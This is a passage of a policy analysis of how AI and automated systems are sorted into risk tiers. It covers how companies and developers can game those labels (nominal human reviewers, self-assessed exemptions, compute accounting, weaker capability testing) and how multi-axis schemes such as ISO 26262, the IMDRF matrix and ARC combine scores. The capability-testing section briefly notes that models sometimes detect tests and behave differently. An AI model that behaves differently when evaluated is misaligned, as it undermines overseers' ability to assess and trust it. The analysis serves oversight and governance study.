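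Tesla disputes the marketing finding, arguing in a lawsuit dated 13 February 2026 that the DMV wrongly labelled it a false advertiser (Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*). In October 2026 a US appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers bring class-action claims over Tesla's self-driving statements, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). There is less dispute about what "self-driving" means. Smith's *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* documents a broad consensus, which includes Tesla, that the term describes only systems whose users need not pay attention.

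### Nominal human review

A company that uses software to make decisions about people can lower its human-role tier by adding a person to the process. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Its examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

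The GDPR allows fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. A company that can say a human made the decision avoids these duties, so it has an incentive to add a human reviewer even if that person never disagrees with the software. Reviewers who try to do the job well also miss many errors, so an outsider can't easily tell a sham review from an ineffective one.

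The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the case, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

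A German court saw that this division of labour could leave OQ without protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because the lender had made the decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU closed this gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Michalsons quotes the ruling. It then sent the case back to the German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, describe the test as whether lenders rely heavily on the scores.

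After this ruling, a company can't escape the rule just by having another company issue the final refusal. But the word "strongly" leaves room for dispute. Suppose a bank's staff overturn one in 1,000 of the refusals that a score recommends. They may be accepting the score without thinking, or the score may nearly always be right. A regulator could find out which by slipping in cases with known errors and counting how many the staff catch.

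SCHUFA's argument is a documented attempt to attribute the decision to the lender, but it doesn't prove bad faith. Credit agencies had long sold scores to lenders who made their own decisions, and the law was unclear until the CJEU ruled.

### New York City's hiring law

Employers judge for themselves whether New York City's Local Law 144 covers them. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit for race and gender bias each year, publish the results and notify applicants. But it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's own judgement, so an employer can argue that its recruiters make the real decisions and the law doesn't apply.

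For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). *Null Compliance* cautions against reading these figures as mass disobedience, because the law gives employers so much discretion over whether their tools are in scope. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the employers used a covered tool, but 9% if 200 did. Outsiders can't tell how many did, so the missing audits could reflect gaming, ignorance of the law or tools that fall outside it.

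Publishing an audit can also give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75, below the 0.8 that auditors commonly treat as a warning sign. An employer can avoid publishing this figure by deciding that its tool is out of scope.

Enforcement did little to change these incentives. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). The Comptroller's audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

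City officials had found one problem among 32 companies. AI Audits USA reports that state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. If all 17 were real, the city detected about 6% of them, close to the 5% chance of detection at which relabelling benefited the hypothetical bank so much. The city has promised more active enforcement.

### The EU's self-assessed exemption

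The EU AI Act contains a similar choice. Article 6 lets a provider decide that its own system is not high-risk, even if Annex III lists the system's purpose. The provider must conclude that the system poses no significant risk and does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing or improperly influencing them
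- prepares material for a person's assessment

A system that profiles people can't qualify. The provider must document its reasoning and show it to the authorities on request. An authority that disagrees can require the provider to treat the system as high-risk, and can fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

Most of these conditions depend on what people do with the output, which the provider may not control. For example, a benefits office might buy a tool that sorts applications into "complete" and "needs attention". If staff read every application, the tool only prepares their work, but if they have time to read only the complete ones, it in effect determines who waits for months. The software is the same in both cases, and the provider could classify it as exempt in good faith.

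Providers also choose a system's intended purpose. A company could sell a general tool for ranking documents and forbid its use on job applications, while expecting some customers to use it for hiring anyway. Those customers would take on a provider's duties, but that helps only if an authority finds out.

This gaming is still only a possibility. The high-risk duties for these uses don't apply until December 2027, so companies have had little reason to claim the exemption and authorities have had no occasion to enforce it.

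### Staying under a compute limit

A developer can lower its compute figure by training a model with less computation or by arguing that some of the computation doesn't count. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. California counts both, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model exceeds the state's threshold. If the law counted only pre-training, the model would fall below the threshold.

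Splitting one large training run into several shorter ones should not help where the law counts later training toward the total, but it could work if a different company does the later training. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore modify Llama with more compute than the EU's systemic-risk threshold without meeting this criterion, although the Commission calls the one-third figure only indicative.

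Distillation changes the count far more. In the earlier example, generating the training data and training the small model together took about 8.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Adding the larger model's training compute would raise the figure more than 400-fold and put the small model well above the EU's limit. But a law that counted this way would also cover thousands of harmless small models, because developers often train them on text from large ones.

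Nobody has shown that a developer used any of these methods to avoid a threshold. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP. That could reflect avoidance, but training is so expensive that developers would try to use less compute even if no law mentioned it.

Researchers could look for bunching, as Ito and Sallee did. If developers were avoiding the limits, unusually many models should have training compute just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders currently lack good enough data for this test, because a factor-of-two error in their estimates would spread any cluster across both sides of the limit.

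Lying about compute is riskier than redesigning the training. A cloud provider's records show how many processors a customer rented and for how long, which is enough to calculate the most computation the customer could have done on them. A developer that owns its data centres is harder to check, and even good records may not show which computation was used for which model.

### Testing below a capability threshold

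Frontier developers write their own capability thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. A developer could get a model into a less restrictive tier just by testing it less thoroughly.

The number of attempts allowed can change how a model is classified. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a dangerous task each time it tries, and the threshold is a 50% success rate. With one attempt per task, the model scores 20% and passes as safe. With ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A determined attacker would probably try more than once, so the higher figure may be the better guide to risk. Better instructions, more time and more tools can also raise a score.

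A developer might also test a model in March, then connect it to web search and specialist software in June. Unless the developer repeats the tests, the label will describe a less capable product than the one people use. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes the results less reliable no matter who runs the test.

A company that can change the threshold can also game the classification that way, without disguising the model. Revisions like Anthropic's are reasonable when researchers learn more about a danger, but outsiders may struggle to tell whether a company made a change for scientific or commercial reasons.

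Developers have also chosen the stricter tier when they could not rule out a dangerous capability, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI with Astra. Companies that only wanted to minimise compliance costs would not have made these decisions. Developers may also care about safety, fear liability or benefit from a reputation for powerful models.

### How the axes compare

| Axis | Who assigns the label | Who can verify it | Cost of shifting it | Documented cases |
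|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human role: cars | Manufacturer | Regulators can check what the driver must do now, but not what the maker intends | Very low, if wording is enough | Tesla's Level 2 label, which remains disputed |
| Human role: decisions about people | Company that uses or supplies the software | Regulators with access to records of individual cases | Low, for a nominal reviewer | SCHUFA's argument that lenders decide; missing audits in New York, with no proof of gaming |
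| Deployment domain | Provider, by stating the intended purpose | Authorities that observe how customers use the system | Low for new wording, high for giving up a market | None yet under the EU exemption |
| Capability | Developer | Outside testers with full access to the model | Low, for weaker or earlier tests | No clear case |
| Training compute | Developer | Cloud providers, in part | Low for a dispute over counting, high for redesigned training | No clear case |

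The number of documented cases is a poor guide to how often gaming happens. The DMV released its notes on Tesla because someone filed a public records request, and anyone can search employers' websites for missing audits. A developer that ran a weak capability test would leave no public trace. The case for ranking human role as the easiest axis to game therefore depends mainly on how little effort companies need to change the label and how hard the label is to check.

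Capability could be nearly as easy to game, since the developer controls both the test and the threshold. But outside testers can repeat a capability test if the developer gives them the model. Checking what role humans play requires watching many people at work over a long period, and they may behave differently when observed.

Although training compute is the hardest figure to falsify, developers may find a compute threshold the easiest limit to avoid without lying, because they can train an equally dangerous model more efficiently and stay below it.

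## Do classifications that combine several axes work better?

Classifications that combine several axes should in principle work better, because harm depends on how often a system fails, whether anyone catches the failure and how much damage follows, and no single axis covers all three. There is little evidence on whether they do in practice. Carmakers and medical regulators have combined factors for years, and newer schemes do the same for AI agents. One of these, the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, has an explicit scoring rule but reports no comparison with real incidents. A scheme's results also depend heavily on how it combines its scores.

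### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

ISO 26262 is the car industry's voluntary standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. Engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate three things:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and means how likely the car is to be in that situation, not how far it drives.
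- **Controllability** runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

A table converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. The mildest combinations need only ordinary quality management (QM). These are the classes for the most severe hazards, S3:

| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | B | C | D |
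| E3 | A | B | C |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E1 | QM | QM | A |

In 2018 the Volpe Center, a US government research institute, applied the method to automated lane centring in a study for NHTSA. One hazard was that the system steers too little and the car leaves its lane. The analysts rated it as follows for a Level 2 car with an inattentive driver:

1. The car is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway.
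2. It leaves the road and hits a rigid object, which could kill someone (S3).
3. Cars spend more than 10% of their operating time in this situation (E4).
4. The driver is not ready to take over (C3).
5. The table gives class D.

With an attentive driver, the study's overall rating for the same hazard is B. If severity and exposure stay at S3 and E4, controllability must have improved to C1.

Both cars are Level 2, so the automation level alone would not show that they are two classes apart. The analysts split Level 2 because of reports of misuse and research on how slowly people take over. In one study, distracted drivers began steering about 0.7 seconds after a warning, while other studies suggested that attention takes about ten seconds to return to the road. A car at 120 km/h travels 23 metres in 0.7 seconds and 333 metres in ten. In simulator experiments cited in a companion report for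 NHTSA, less than an hour of automated driving slowed drivers' braking responses by 0.8 to 1.5 seconds.

An attentive driver doesn't always lower the class. The analysts rated excessive steering as D at every level, even Level 1, perhaps because a sudden swerve leaves too little time to react. They also rated every applicable hazard as D at Levels 3 to 5, so the method can't rank those levels against each other. ISO 26262 gives no clear guidance on controllability for Levels 4 and 5, where a car may have no steering wheel, so the analysts assumed the worst case.

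An ASIL shows how much protection a function needs, not how many crashes it will cause. It leaves out how often the electronics fail, one of the four factors in expected harm. It also covers only malfunctions. The Ford that hit a stationary car in San Antonio had cruise control designed not to slow for stationary vehicles at high speed, so the method would not cover that hazard.

### The medical-software matrix

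The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a simpler scheme in 2014. It classifies medical software by combining how serious the patient's condition is with how much the software's output counts in decisions about their care. FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* describes the four categories, with category IV covering the software that has the highest impact on patients.

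| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software that diagnoses strokes from brain scans would be in category IV, but software that only gives doctors background information about the same patients would be in category II. The matrix combines deployment domain with something close to human role. It assumes that doctors won't let background information override their own judgement, although the pathology experts described earlier sometimes abandoned correct judgements after seeing an AI's advice.

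IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the matrix with other features, including the software's degree of autonomy. One example is software that handles normal results by itself and sends only abnormal ones to a clinician. The clinician can then catch false alarms but not missed disease, because nobody reviews the results the software classifies as normal. A single label such as "human review" would hide this difference.

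IMDRF says there is no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability of a software failure. It suggests assuming the failure happens and estimating the other parts of the risk where possible. It also warns that completely rigid categories may not be possible or useful, since the features interact and don't all matter equally.

### The ARC framework for AI agents

ARC, which the Responsible AI Institute published in July 2026, is for organisations that build their own agents. The user picks one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels and scores the agent from 1 to 3 on 12 dimensions. The dimensions include what the agent may do, how many systems it can reach, how many people a failure could affect, how sensitive its data are and whether anyone can undo its actions. Two further checklists, on the agent's basic properties and on special risks such as handling personal data, don't affect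 the tier.

The scoring rule has three steps:

1. An agent is in Tier 3, high risk, if any dimension scores 3 or its autonomy is at level five.
2. Otherwise, it is in Tier 2 if any dimension scores 2 or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy at level three or four can also lift a borderline case into this tier.
3. It is in Tier 1 only if every dimension scores 1.

The average never changes the result, because it can't reach 1.5 unless a dimension scores 2 or more, and a single 2 is already enough for Tier 2. ARC's tiers therefore depend only on the highest score, although its developers say that averaging helps to separate the lower two tiers.

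They applied it to a typical example of each of seven kinds of agent.

| Agent | Average score | Dimensions scored 3 | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 2.33 | Autonomy, compounding of actions, memory, data sensitivity | 3 |
| Tool-using agent | 2.08 | System reach, routes by which data can leave | 3 |
| Physical agent, such as a robotaxi | 1.92 | Autonomy, authority to act, scale of harm, reversibility | 3 |
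| Decision-support system | 1.42 | Data sensitivity | 3 |
| Transaction agent | 1.25 | None | 2 |
| Code autocomplete | 1.17 | None | 2 |
| Knowledge assistant | 1.17 | None | 2 |

Four of the seven are in the top tier and none is in the bottom tier. An agent that only advises people is ranked above one that makes payments, because the advising agent may handle regulated data.

The transaction agent's tier also depends on a doubtful score. ARC describes such agents as executing purchases and payments, and its rubric gives 3 for "full transaction execution authority". Yet its example gives the agent 1 for authority to act, the score for read-only or advisory systems. Changing only that score to 3 would move the agent to Tier 3.

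ARC assigns a group of agents the tier of its riskiest member. This may be too lenient, because Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of agents could behave much less safely than a single agent running on the same model.

### Singapore's framework and agent profiles

Singapore's government launched its framework for agents in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), lists factors for organisations to weigh.

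| Part of the risk | Factors |
|---|---|
| How bad the harm could be | Setting and tolerance for error, sensitive data, access to external systems, range of actions, reversibility |
| How likely it is | Autonomy, task complexity, exposure to external systems, reliance on outside suppliers, system complexity |

Access to external systems appears in both rows because an agent can damage those systems and pick up malicious instructions from them. The list has no scores or formula, so two companies could weigh the same factors and reach different conclusions.

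IMDA includes an example from Dayos, an automation company that built an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles the lowest-risk 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For the next 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it doesn't touch the riskiest 10%, such as security changes.

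In ARC, more autonomy raises an agent's tier, whereas at Dayos a higher tier reduces the agent's autonomy. If Dayos follows its own rule, the agent will cause no incidents in the top tier, however dangerous those requests are. The case study reports annual savings of $121,000 in software licences but no error rates.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe an agent by a profile with four dimensions instead of a single tier. The dimensions are autonomy, efficacy (the agent's power to affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality (the range of tasks it can do). They profile the Go-playing program AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and a Waymo car.

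A profile preserves differences that a single score would hide. AlphaGo and a Waymo car are both specialized, but only the car can run someone over. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that rules that ignore such differences could burden harmless agents and leave dangerous ones with too little oversight. However, a regulator deciding whether an agent needs an audit still has to turn the four dimensions into a yes or no.

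### Adding, multiplying or taking the highest score

The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. The scores below are invented and run from 1 to 5, with 5 the most dangerous.

| System | Harmful ability | Stakes of the setting | Lack of supervision | Sum | Product | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe assistant whose model could help design a pandemic virus | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Office scheduling tool | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 3 |
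| Hospital triage tool | 3 | 5 | 3 | 11 | 45 | 5 |
| Photo filter that runs unsupervised | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Adding the scores on each axis ranks the recipe assistant level with the scheduling tool and the photo filter, because its harmless setting offsets its ability to cause catastrophic harm. This would be reasonable if the setting reliably contained the system, as it does for a vehicle that can't leave a military base. But a user may be able to ask the recipe assistant about viruses.

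**Multiplying** the scores makes the problem worse here, since the recipe assistant now ranks below the scheduling tool. Expected harm is a product of actual quantities, and scores can misrepresent their relative sizes. A 5 for ability may stand for a million times as much damage as a 1. Suppose the assistant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a $1 billion disaster, while the scheduling tool makes ten mistakes a year that cost $1,000 each. The expected annual losses are $100,000 for the assistant and $10,000 for the scheduling tool, so the assistant should rank higher.

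**Taking the highest score** catches the recipe assistant but also puts the photo filter in the top tier. The more dimensions a scheme has, the more often a single high score will put a system there. If each of 12 dimensions independently had a 10% chance of scoring 3, a rule like ARC's would put 72% of agents in Tier 3. With four dimensions, the share would be 34%. In practice, scores on different dimensions tend to rise together, which would make these shares smaller. ARC's developers accept that critics may find the rule too restrictive, but argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one.

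The two older schemes both add scores across their axes. In ISO 26262, the three class numbers are added, and a sum of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. The medical matrix can also be reproduced by numbering its rows and columns from 1 to 3 and adding them. Adding can work well when each step multiplies risk by a similar factor, such as ten, because it is then equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities.

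Under ISO 26262, a hazard that could kill someone can need only quality management if the situation is rare and the driver can easily cope. This is sensible for cars, where a single failure usually endangers only a few people. It would be a poor model for pandemics, partly because the highest severity class, S3, covers both one death and a million.

Under ISO 26262, engineers add the ratings within each driving situation, then give the hazard its worst class across all situations. A scheme for AI could similarly put any model with a catastrophic ability in the top tier and classify the rest by estimates of expected harm.

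### Checks against later incidents

ARC's developers describe their scores as illustrative and do not compare the tiers with incidents. That comparison would be difficult with existing records. The Agent Incident Registry lacks the data on tool access and reversibility needed to reconstruct several of the 12 scores.

The lane-centring ratings are also expert judgements. The Volpe analysts found that the national crash databases had no code for crashes caused by lane-keeping or lane-centring failures. They used recalls and owners' complaints to identify ways the systems might fail, not to test whether class D hazards cause more harm than class B ones.

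The FDA's highest-risk medical devices had more recalls, which indirectly supports combining factors. But the FDA's three device classes differ from the software matrix's four categories, and most of those devices contained no AI.

A fair test would compare how well a combined score and the best single axis predict later incidents. Combining axes could add little if they overlap. Suppose two axes each have a correlation of 0.3 with harm, so each explains 9% of the variation. Together they explain 18% if they are uncorrelated, but only 10% if the correlation between them is 0.8. Several of ARC's dimensions probably overlap, because an agent that can reach many systems can usually affect many people.

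### Cost, disagreement and room for judgement

Classifications that combine several axes take more work than a compute threshold, which requires only one number. The lane-centring study included five hazards, 48 driving situations and six automation cases, or 1,440 combinations for one generic feature.

Developers may also be unable to get some of the information. Caputo and colleagues argue that risk tiers should reflect users' abilities and the wider environment as well as what a model can do. They suggest that government AI institutes provide information companies lack, such as how capable likely attackers are. They would estimate likelihood and severity numerically where possible and use scenarios elsewhere, since harms such as damage to fundamental rights may not be quantifiable.

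More scores also give raters more chances to disagree, and ARC's developers name subjective scoring as a main limitation. Cihon and colleagues' raters often disagreed about the actions an agent could take, which is one of ARC's dimensions. If the highest score sets the tier, a rater who wrongly gives a 3 on 5% of dimensions will put about 46% of agents that deserve no 3 in the top tier. Averaging the scores would reduce the effect of a single mistake, but it would equally reduce the effect of a single real danger.

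Under ARC, the organisation that builds an agent also scores it. A highest-score rule is hard to game when an agent has several high scores, because the organisation would have to lower all of them. But the decision-support system is in Tier 3 only because of its data, so calling those data "confidential" instead of "regulated" would move it to Tier 2 without making anyone safer. A rule based on totals would let the organisation lower the total with easy improvements, such as deleting the agent's memory after each session, while leaving the most dangerous feature alone.
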